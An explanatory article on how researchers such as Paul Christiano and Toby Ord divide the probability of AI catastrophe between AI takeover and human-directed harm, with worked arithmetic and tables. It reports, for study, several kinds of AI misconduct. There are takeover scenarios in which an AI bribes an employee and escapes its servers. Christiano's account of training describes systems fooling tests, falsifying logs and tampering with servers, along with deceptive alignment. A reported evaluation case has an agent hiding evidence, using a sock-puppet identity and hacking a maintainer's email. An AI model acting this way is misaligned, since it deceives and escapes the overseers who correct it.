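# How individual researchers divide the risk of AI catastrophe between AI takeover and human-directed harm

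## What it means to split the probability of AI catastrophe

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often express their worry as a single number called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is the probability that AI causes a disaster from which humanity never recovers. This number doesn't specify how the disaster would happen. An AI system might seize power against the wishes of everyone who built it, or a dictator might do the damage with an AI system that works exactly as ordered. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the two broad paths that worry experts as people losing control of very powerful AI and people weaponising it.

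A split divides a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe among its possible causes. Someone who puts the total at 20% might assign 12 percentage points to AI systems taking over, 6 to people using AI destructively, and 2 to anything else. Most public estimates are not split this way, but four people have published figures that allow at least a partial split: Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback; the philosopher Toby Ord; the essayist Scott Alexander; and the AI researcher Andrew Critch.

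### The argument of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a long post accusing the companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In the same post, which the computer scientist Cal Newport reprinted, he said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

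Hubinger's figure is well specified for an estimate of this kind. He gave an outcome, the death of everyone, and a deadline, but no cause. The remark about alignment suggests that he was thinking mostly of AI systems that nobody can control, but he did not say how much of the 10% they account for, or whether it includes a plague that terrorists engineer with AI's help.

Other estimates circulating that week were less precisely defined. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and he now told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Elon Musk had given estimates as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios,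 which collected several of these estimates, called "doom" a catch-all and did not break any of them down by cause. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" without spelling out what those outcomes were. This prompted Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, to ask what outcomes are similarly bad to extinction, a fair question that the field does have an answer to.

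Loosely worded estimates also change when other people repeat them. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, added the condition "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's estimate, which changes what is being estimated. Hubinger's post has no such condition. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support the number, but also changed its deadline from a decade away to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" as a chance of human extinction, and compared it with an expert panel's 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Some of that gap must be real disagreement, but it is unclear how much comes from Amodei and the panel estimating different events.

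Most of the criticism that month was about whether anyone should state such numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that stating a probability implies expertise nobody has, since no one has observed an extinction caused by AI. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's view that a forecast needs an objective measure and a deadline. Some forecasts meet that standard better than p(doom) does. Harford cites a project in which AI models put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. But even these forecasts, as he reports them, are totals for AI as a whole, so they give an outcome and a date without specifying who or what would cause the deaths.

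That omission also matters to people outside forecasting. Lennard (2026) complained in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI war machines. An AI weapon that does what its owner wants is a case of human-directed harm, but readers cannot tell whether a headline figure for "doom" includes that danger.

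### Takeover, human direction and the cases between

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot take it back. Misaligned systems pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes one way this might happen. A company sets an AI system to produce engaging social media posts. The system is misaligned because training on human behaviour has given it something like a drive to survive, which nobody asked for. It works out that people could switch it off, so it bribes and frightens an employee of another firm into handing over a more general AI system. It then instructs that system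 to break it out of its servers and take over the internet. Some people side with the machines but most do not, and the machines' side wins the world war that follows. The takeover is then complete, but many people are still alive and live pleasant lives under AI control. Extinction comes later, when the AI systems no longer need people to run the economy and begin to use living things, including humans, as raw material.

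The order of events in that story shows why takeover and extinction have separate probabilities. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also argues that AI systems misaligned enough to seize power might still care slightly about keeping people alive, or might expect some other party to reward them for doing so. Ord's term *existential catastrophe* means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, by a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, or by a dystopia with no way out, as the forum writer MichaelA explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. If Critch and Tsimerman had ended their story with the survivors entertained but permanently powerless, it would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, which is the usual answer to Benthall's question. However, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in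 *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reserves "x-risk", a common abbreviation of "existential risk", for extinction by AI alone, so a figure for x-risk in his sense should be lower than one in Ord's.

In a human-directed catastrophe, the AI follows its controllers' instructions, and the harm comes from what they tell it to do. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robotics companies are at war with their own governments. One company secretly uses its robots to build a laboratory and make a lethal pathogen, vaccinates its staff, and sends out drones to release the disease, hoping to use the vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies, although no machine needs to disobey for this to happen. A human-directed catastrophe could also occur without mass death. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes a state by using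 AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal would otherwise stop them. If the group's power then became worldwide and permanent, the result would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, even if the AI had followed instructions throughout.

AI systems can obey their instructions and still produce a result that nobody wanted. Critch and Tsimerman also imagine national leaders who write "red lines" into the software of their drone fleets. The fleets enforce the lines as programmed, but each counterattack crosses another line, and the exchange grows into a war that kills almost everyone.

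Some catastrophes don't fit well under either AI takeover or human-directed harm. In Critch and Tsimerman's case of unintended mass death, robots gain legal rights, then jobs, then most of the votes. Solar panels cover the farmland because they pay better than food, and people starve, though no one planned it. A forecaster could count this as takeover because machines end up holding the power, or exclude it because no machine set out to seize it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls something close to this "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to systems too fast or too opaque for them to supervise. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it, if disruption is severe enough. MichaelA's list of AI catastrophes adds systems that try to follow instructions but make a ruinous mistake,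 and systems that upset the nuclear balance by working as intended.

Official classifications also use a third class. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute. In a forecaster's split, the remainder is the part that belongs neither to takeover nor clearly to human direction.

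### Adding and multiplying

Each of these numbers is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person expects an event. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% thinks it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, which is why Hinton told CNN, as Axios reports, that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". Two forecasters can therefore reach very different numbers without either having miscalculated.

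The probability of an AI catastrophe from one cause cannot exceed the probability from all causes combined, but survey answers don't always follow this rule. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, recalls a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical answer was 5% for AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified humanity losing control of AI. Perhaps no individual researcher gave contradictory answers, since these figures describe the group. Even so, naming a cause seems to have raised the estimate, when it should have lowered it or left it unchanged.

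A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Forecasters often build an estimate from a chain of these. Take an invented forecaster who gives a 60% chance that someone builds very powerful AI by 2050. If someone does, she thinks it 40% likely that the AI is misaligned; and if it is misaligned, 50% likely that it takes over. The probability of takeover is the product:

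0.60 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.12, or 12%.

She also thinks that, if someone builds powerful AI, there is a 10% chance that people use an obedient version of it to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying this by the 60% chance that someone builds it gives 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%. She leaves 2% for everything else. Because these are three separate ways a catastrophe could happen this century, she adds their probabilities and gets 20%.

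Estimates for takeover and human-directed catastrophe should be compared under the same condition. Assuming powerful AI exists, her figure for takeover is 20% (0.40 × 0.50) and her figure for human-directed catastrophe is 10%. Without that assumption, her figure for human-directed catastrophe is 6%. Someone who compares the 20% with the 6% will conclude that she considers takeover more than three times as likely as human-directed catastrophe, when on either consistent basis it is twice as likely.

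The other mistake is to add the probabilities of overlapping categories. Suppose a general uses AI to take over his country, and the AI later turns on him and keeps control. If such cases account for 2 percentage points of both the 12% and the 6%, the combined probability is 16%, not 18%. Critch and Tsimerman avoid this overlap by assigning each event to one category. They first ask whether anyone or anything intended to kill. If not, the event is unintentional. If so, they look for intent in states, then institutions, then individuals, and finally the AI itself, and use the first category that fits. If a government and an AI both intended a mass killing, they therefore assign it to the government. Checking the AI first would move all such cases to the AI category, changing the shares even if nobody's view of the future had changed.

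### From a split to a ratio

Dividing one part by the other gives the ratio. The invented forecaster has 12% for takeover and 6% for human direction, or two to one. The ratio leaves out the total, so someone with 0.2% and 0.1% has the same ratio but a much lower estimate of the risk. Some people publish only a share. The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton, in an interview that AI Impacts summarised, attributed only around half of the existential risk from AI to misalignment, and said that other things such as misuse matter too. That gives no total, and it doesn't imply that he rates misuse equal to misalignment, because "other things" may include much besides misuse.

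The ratio also omits the remainder, which can be badly misleading. In the table below, a second invented forecaster has the same 20% total but is unsure how to classify most of it.

| | Takeover | Human-directed | Remainder | Ratio | If the remainder is all takeover | If it is all human-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 12% | 6% | 2% | 2 to 1 | 7 to 3 | 3 to 2 |
| Second forecaster | 4% | 2% | 14% | 2 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

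Both forecasters rate takeover twice as likely as human-directed harm, but this ratio leaves out the cases they could not classify, which is where they differ. For the first forecaster, takeover stays ahead however those cases are assigned. The second forecaster's ratio is almost uninformative, because her unclassified cases outweigh the classified ones and could put human-directed harm ahead.

The ratio between the two probabilities reflects whether flawed values in AI systems or flawed people in charge of them are the greater danger, which affects how far AI should defer to people. If most of the risk is takeover, there is a strong case for AI that accepts correction and shutdown even when it disagrees, because its judgement is the thing most likely to be wrong. If most of the risk is human-directed, the same deference gives a would-be dictator a workforce that never refuses, and an AI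 that declines some orders starts to look like a safeguard. The ratio alone cannot settle how deferential AI should be, since a design that lowers one probability may raise the other by a different amount. Still, someone who thinks takeover is ten times more likely than human-directed catastrophe will probably favour a different AI design from someone who thinks the reverse.

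## Christiano's 2023 split and his 2026 warnings

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. His split comes from a short post he wrote in April 2023, after some people misread probabilities he had quoted on a podcast. In it, he answered several versions of the question "how likely is disaster?" He said that only one of his figures, a 15% chance that AI systems built by people take over, was really related to his day job. He offered all of them as best guesses, accurate to about half a significant figure.

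### How the 46% adds up

Christiano put a 46% probability on humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI, by which he means AI that makes human labour obsolete. He divided the 46% into three parts, then divided the takeover part again.

| Part of the total | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by AI that humans build | 15% |
| – by AI that other AI builds later | 7% |
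| Most people die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Other irreversible mistakes | 15% |
| **Total (22 + 9 + 15)** | **46%** |

Christiano counts an outcome as a takeover if AI systems govern the world and people failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. Nobody has to die, and he allowed that the future might not be terrible by some objective standard, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average. The AI systems also don't have to seize power. The robots that end up with most of the votes in Critch and Tsimerman's story would meet his definition as long as they cared little about people. His 22% therefore includes some outcomes that another forecaster would leave in the remainder.

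He split the 22% according to who builds the dangerous system. The 15% is for a takeover by AI that people build, and it covers anything that happens before human thinking is basically obsolete as a form of labour. The 7% is for futures in which the AI that people build doesn't take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover happens later.

The 9% is the probability Christiano gave to most people (more than half) dying without a takeover, either as a direct consequence of building AI or in a period of rapid change soon afterwards. His examples of causes were more destructive war and terrorism. He included the whole 9% in a total for irreversible outcomes, which treats the death of most people as nearly the same event as extinction. He later conceded that this was imprecise.

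The last 15% covers every other way of getting things permanently wrong while technology is moving very fast. Christiano's examples were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. This figure is separate from the other 15% in the table.

These parts can be added because Christiano described the 9% as additional to takeover. A war that began under human command and ended with AI systems in charge would presumably count as takeover, so no outcome is counted twice. The parts also cover roughly the same period. The ten years start when powerful AI arrives, so the 46% is conditional on its arrival and has no calendar date. Christiano gave no deadline for the 22%, but when a reader asked, he said that almost all of it falls within the same ten years. In all the figures, he allowed for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a disaster.

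Christiano would not have called the whole 46% a risk "from AI". He thought there was a good chance that AI would speed up change in general and that something else would kill people soon afterwards in calendar time. One reader pointed out that this meant most of the 46% was not "from AI" in Christiano's sense. Subtracting the takeover risk leaves 24 of the 46 points.

### The same futures, counted by deaths

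Christiano also estimated a 20% probability that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes. This estimate overlaps with the 46%, so adding the two would count the 9 points and half of the takeover probability twice.

Combining the two divisions in one table shows where they overlap. Christiano published the totals and the deaths. The survival column is the totals minus the deaths, which assumes that his "other irreversible mistakes" leave most people alive.

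| | Most people die within ten years | Most people survive that long (calculated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| War, terrorism and similar causes | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Other irreversible mistakes | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| **Total** | **20%** | **26%** | **46%** |

A commenter pointed out that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years, so more than half of takeovers could eventually kill most people. If takeovers did so after the ten years in a further 3% of futures, the commenter calculated, the share would rise to 64%.

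Takeover's lead in the table also depends on which outcomes are counted. Across all irreversible outcomes, Christiano gives takeover 22 percentage points and war, terrorism and similar causes 9. Among futures in which most people die soon, he gives takeover 11 points and the other causes the same 9, a ratio of 1.2 to 1 (calculated from his figures, like every ratio here). Most of takeover's lead therefore comes from futures in which people lose control but stay alive.

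### How much of it is human-directed

Christiano never gave a figure for human-directed catastrophe, and none of his three parts matches the term. The 9% comes closest, since people choose to start wars and carry out terrorist attacks, and AI that follows orders could make both far more destructive. But he named them only as examples, and most people could also die in a catastrophe nobody intended, such as an accident with a new technology or the exchange of drone strikes in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

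The 15% for other mistakes is harder to classify because it covers several kinds of failure, and Christiano didn't say how the 15 points divide among them. It would include an AI-enabled coup that became worldwide and permanent, since that would be a dystopia under human direction. It also includes people driving themselves crazy, which nobody would be directing, and unwise commitments, such as, perhaps, a treaty or constitution that everyone signed in good faith.

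So the ratio depends on shares he didn't specify. The table below shows four possibilities. All its figures are invented except the 22%, the 9% and the 15%.

| What counts as human-directed | Human-directed | Takeover to human-directed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the 9% | 3% | 7.3 to 1 |
| All of the 9% | 9% | 2.4 to 1 |
| All of the 9% and half of the 15% | 16.5% | 1.3 to 1 |
| All of the 9% and all of the 15% | 24% | 0.9 to 1 |

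The ratio of takeover to human-directed harm could be as low as 0.9 to 1, and it has no upper limit because the human-directed part of the 9% could be small. For the two risks to be equal, all of the 9% and 13 of the other 15 percentage points would have to be human-directed, which is hard to reconcile with a list that includes mass insanity and unwise commitments. Christiano therefore probably thought takeover was the more likely of the two. The ratio of 2.4 to 1 is closest to his own examples, but he never stated it and might not accept it.

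One could also leave out the 7%, on the grounds that nobody designing AI today has much influence over the systems that later AI will build. The comparison is then 15% for takeover by AI that humans build against 9%, or 1.7 to 1.

### Why takeover got 22%

*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), a talk Christiano gave to other researchers two months before the post, describes the path to catastrophe he considered most likely. It starts with AI systems doing useful work nearly everywhere. They run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most of the world's code, handle litigation, and would fight any war. Few people understand the most important fields, so AI systems have to monitor other AI systems. Christiano thought that by this stage the systems could probably disempower humanity if they all wanted to. He expected them to have this ability even in his optimistic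 futures, where they don't want to use it.

His explanation of why they might want to starts with training. Developers who cannot follow an AI system's decisions will judge it by results and reward it when the results look good. A system can raise its score by doing the job well, but also by flattering the person scoring it, writing code that fools the tests, falsifying the logs, or tampering with a server so that engineers can't find out what went wrong. In the most extreme case, AI systems that have jointly disempowered humanity can keep their high scores permanently, because no one could go back and lower them.

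Developers will catch some of the smaller cheats and penalise them. This might teach a system not to cheat, or to cheat only when nobody will notice. Both policies avoid the penalty, and Christiano said it was very unclear which one training would produce. He also thought a related failure, deceptive alignment, was plausible. A deceptively aligned system behaves well during training because it has other aims and expects good behaviour to serve them. He said that if these problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably turn up in advance.

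He gave a shorter version that spring in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported. He said "the most likely way we die" involves people who have already deployed a lot of AI everywhere, rather than AI that "comes out of the blue and kills everyone".

This is an argument that takeover could happen, and Christiano's 22% estimate is far from a prediction that it will. In the comments under his post, he said he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be. He didn't know whether deceptive alignment occurs in practice, whether models that learn to answer easy questions honestly will also be honest about hard ones, or how much intellectual work AI will do for people before it can take over. The last of these matters because some of that work could go into alignment. He had little sympathy for confidence in either direction. He suggested that someone who was sure the problem is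 real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures.

His 15% estimate that human-built AI would take over assumed that people would try to prevent it. If nobody did, he would put the chance at about 50%. From these figures, we can calculate that he expected prevention to remove about 70% of the risk. If the neglect continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover was 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. He still saw a 50% chance of avoiding a takeover without any policy, because companies might fix the problem simply to make a good product.

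A more pessimistic commenter put the chance of disaster above 95% if society failed to respond effectively. Part of the gap between 95% and Christiano's 50% comes from their different conditions. Christiano was imagining that nobody tries to prevent disaster, while the commenter was imagining that whatever people try proves insufficient, which makes a bad outcome close to guaranteed. Christiano himself doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition, since it is hard to separate voluntary precautions from regulation, or either of them from ordinary business. He still thought a real disagreement remained, because he had not found the arguments for takeover as a strong default persuasive.

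Like Redwood Research, Christiano thought many people might survive a takeover because AI systems could care about humans a little. They could pick up some ordinary morality, or develop messy values that include a bit of concern for people. He also found it plausible that AI systems would spare humans as part of an implicit bargain with agents they never meet, an idea called acausal trade. But he thought a world run by AI systems that care only slightly about people would be bad whether or not people survived, and he said that the exact chance of everyone dying made little difference to what he chose to work on.

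### A similar figure for takeover, a lower one for everything else

One commenter replied with a rough estimate that makes a useful comparison, because it agrees with Christiano on takeover and on little else. The commenter set aside 33% for outcomes that fit none of the usual categories. Within the other 67%, they gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse, mainly because AI will be very good at generating weapons. If that didn't happen, they thought it 60% likely that people solve alignment before AI becomes able to take over, and 40% likely that takeover comes first. The published results were 24% for takeover and 31% for doom overall, and the steps reproduce them:

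Takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24%.

Misuse: 0.67 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%.

The ratio of takeover to misuse is then about 3.6 to 1. The commenter stated neither the ratio nor the 7%, and declined to classify 33%, which is larger than the share for either takeover or misuse.

The two takeover figures, 22% and 24%, are nearly the same. Outside takeover, Christiano had 24% and the commenter had 7%. The commenter said the main difference was being "more skeptical" of risks that don't involve takeover, because the world is really robust and derailing it would take active effort.

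Christiano replied that he considered the world reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures that lack outside feedback to correct them. He didn't elaborate, but for example, the survivors of a new weapon that kills a million people have every reason to change course, while a society that locks itself into a bad constitution or slowly loses touch with reality gets no comparable shock. This would explain why he put only 9% on deaths outside takeover but 15% on other irreversible mistakes. The commenter agreed with the reply, so the two may have differed less than their numbers did.

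Another reader found it striking that humanity "going crazy" could be roughly as dangerous as AI takeover. The reader wondered whether it might be the better problem to work on, since hardly anyone was working on it. Someone replied that it would probably be much harder to influence because it comes later, when people have huge amounts of superhuman AI labour.

### The figures of autumn 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee in September 2026. According to Axios, he wrote at the time that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his view that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That month he also put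 the chance that humans lose control in a catastrophic way at 4% for the next year and 15% for the next three years, according to *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026).

He gave three public lectures in Toronto on November 9, 10 and 11 (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the first at length. A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where Christiano spoke as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. The estimates from these months cover different periods and depend on different conditions.

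| When | What | Within | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of human control | 1 year | All things considered | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of human control | 3 years | All things considered | 15% |
| 9 November | AI takeover | 6–12 months | None stated | "Meaningful" |
| 9 November | AI takeover | 3 years | None stated | "High" |
| 9 November | AI takeover | 3 years | AI development goes as fast as possible | About 50% |
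| 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| 16 November | Superintelligence | 1 year | Development does not slow | About one in three |

He used "superintelligence" to mean AI that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. His definition of takeover had also shifted a little since 2023, from whether the AI shares human values to whether anyone can stop it. He now described AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth. Neither an ordinary person nor the American president could stop them, any more than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He still kept death separate from takeover. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after, and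 said that even if they lived, human self-determination would end.

It isn't clear that Christiano's one-year estimate rose between September and November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported his phrase "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" as about 10%, but Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude. His earlier estimate of 4% was already closer to 10% in proportional terms, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He may have become more worried in those two months or described the same belief more loosely.

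If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence, the one-in-three chance of superintelligence is a rough upper limit on his one-year figures. The probability of takeover in a year of development at full speed would then be between somewhat over 10% and about 33%. This range is a calculation that treats "full speed" and "does not slow" as the same condition.

Christiano's 2026 percentages are close to his 2023 ones. In 2023 he gave human-built AI a 15% chance of taking over all things considered, and about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. In September 2026 he gave 15% all things considered, and in November about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can. The events and conditions don't match exactly, but the main difference is that the new figures cover only three years, while the old ones had no time limit. Since the new figures leave out everything after that, his total estimate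 for takeover has probably risen too, though he didn't say by how much. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, except for the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

The timing changed because AI companies are automating their own research. Christiano worries that this could lead to a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and he thinks people would quite likely lose control along the way. Constantin reports that Christiano also pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

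In the lectures he described a case from earlier in 2026 that resembles the cheating he had imagined three years before. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts how an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, while working on a challenge in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When human maintainers got in its way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second identity that posed as a user of the product to argue for the change, and hacked a maintainer's email. This is much closer to the tampered server than to the flattery in his 2023 series. One agent in one evaluation doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs, but it is the kind of experimental evidence he had expected to see if the problem was real.

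Christiano also said that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was "an AI accident". Taken literally, this implies a probability above about 20%, because heart disease causes roughly a fifth of deaths in the United States. In 2023, he put the probability of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. But he attached no figure to the later remark, which he made in a public lecture and may not have meant so precisely.

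Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, wrongly attributes to Christiano a widely repeated estimate of a 20% chance that within a year people are dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage. Dellinger, whom Wilkins cites, attributes that statement to Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research. Wilkins also applied the coin flip to "the next year or so", when Christiano had given it three years and made it conditional on the fastest possible development.

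### What happened to the other half

None of the probabilities that the press reported from the lectures or the interview covers people misusing AI. Christiano revised the takeover part of his 2023 split and left the rest unchanged.

People do appear in his 2026 argument, but mostly as a reason why AI might get out of control. In the second lecture, described in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that an AI system working against human control could recruit human allies and turn rival groups against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from AI or from "a government abusing AI or tech companies abusing AI". He presented this abuse as something the public might wrongly suspect, and did not say how likely it was to happen.

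Rivalry between states plays a similar role in the argument. Christiano told Patel that AI companies' security is too weak to keep a very powerful system, or the methods for building one, from leaking or being stolen. If an adversary such as China had the technology, stopping would be too risky for American developers, even if they saw their models going wrong. According to Gibbs, Christiano called this one of the likeliest ways to end up in an extremely bad situation. Although the theft would be a deliberate human act, he worries most that everyone would then race ahead and lose control, which he would count as takeover. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms, and to train no bigger or smarter models, until they can protect those algorithms.

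These statements don't provide a good way to update the 2023 ratio. Dividing the 15% from September 2026 by the old 9% gives 1.7 to 1, but the 15% covers three calendar years and the 9% covers ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano's 2023 estimates may also have changed, because his 9% for war and terrorism and his 15% for other mistakes both came partly from technology changing faster than people can cope with, and he now expects it to change faster than he did then.

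## Ord's one in ten for unaligned AI, and what it includes

Christiano listed deaths outside AI takeover separately. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, divided the risks differently in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about dangers that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, from asteroids to engineered plagues. He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His table has a single line for AI, labelled "unaligned artificial intelligence".

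| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | As a percentage (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | 0.3% together |
| **Total** | **About 1 in 6** | **About 17%** |

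"Anthropogenic" means caused by people. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are too small to change the total.

Ord's estimates for the individual risks add up to almost 19%, more than his total of 1 in 6, because the risks can overlap. If the risks are independent, the total is about 18%, or 1 in 5.6, which Ord seems to have rounded to 1 in 6. Unaligned AI makes up roughly 60% of his total.

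### Where the 10% comes from

Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, recorded Ord's own arithmetic. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he gave humanity an 80% chance of coming through the transition in charge of its own future, which leaves a 20% chance that it doesn't:

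0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, or 10%.

Ord's 1 in 5 is the estimate to compare with Christiano's 22% for takeover, because both are conditional on very powerful AI existing. The two are nearly the same, although Ord's covers whatever is left of the century and Christiano's covers only about ten years.

Ord took the 50% from the general view of AI researchers. For the 20%, he argued that humans, rather than animals such as blackbirds and orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because humans are more intelligent and can communicate, learn and work together across generations. An AI system that surpassed humans in these abilities would remove that advantage. Humans might still keep control if the system shared their values, but Ord thought nobody knew how to make it do so.

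When Ord wrote the book, a leading route to such AI combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to act in the way that earns the most reward. Developers couldn't write all human values into a reward. A capable system with the wrong reward would resist correction, since the corrected version would earn less by the original standard. It would also gather computers, money and human helpers, because these are useful for almost any aim. Ord's argument then reaches much the same conclusion as Christiano's, though Christiano expected a world already full of AI systems and Ord mostly had one system in mind.

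Even so, Ord thought humanity was four times as likely to keep control as to lose it. His estimates allow for the possibility that people start taking the dangers very seriously, so the 1 in 5 does not assume that everyone ignores the problem.

### Misuse in the text but not in the table

Ord's table has no line for people misusing AI. His text focuses on an AI system seizing control because he finds that the most plausible existential risk from AI, but it also names two other dangers, which are people gradually handing more power to AI systems with inhuman values and people deliberately misusing extremely powerful AI. He says experts disagree about which of these threats is the greatest, and he gives no separate number for any of them.

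Ord also never says exactly what "unaligned" means, as Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA, pointed out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. An AI system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator and with hardly anyone else, so one could reasonably call it either aligned or unaligned. Ord leans towards the broader meaning, which counts such a system as unaligned, when he warns that builders may not be trying to align a system with human values and may want it to win wars or maximise profits. In the 2020 interview he was no clearer, describing the 10% as the chance that "we" lose control of the future in a negative way. Nearly everyone would lose control under a world dictator with obedient AI, but the comparison with orangutans is about losing control to something that isn't human.

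Some misuse of AI probably belongs on other lines of the table. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and the most radical scientific experiments. An AI-enabled coup that became worldwide and permanent would fit under dystopias. A plague that terrorists designed with AI's help would fit under engineered pandemics, which is where Ord discussed it in *The Precipice Revisited*, the text of a February 2024 talk. He argued that new biological techniques were already spreading quickly to people with less skill and simpler laboratories, and that language models speed this up. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people who can, the more likely it is that one of them will try.

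Ord's table mostly sorts catastrophes by what does the damage, so human-directed harm is spread across several lines. For example, according to Wiblin and colleagues, Ord estimates that wars between great powers effectively contribute more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century, but his line for nuclear war is only a tenth of a point. The rest must come from other dangers that war makes worse, and some of it could be inside the 1 in 10 for AI, for instance if a government at war rushes out a system it can't control.

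### Aird's readings and the ratios they give

Aird listed five kinds of AI catastrophe that Ord's 1 in 10 estimate might include. The right-hand column sorts them into takeover, human-directed harm and other.

| Kind of catastrophe | Where it belongs in a split |
|---|---|
| The AI isn't trying to do what its operators want, and may seize power | Takeover |
| The AI tries to do what they want but makes a catastrophic mistake | Remainder |
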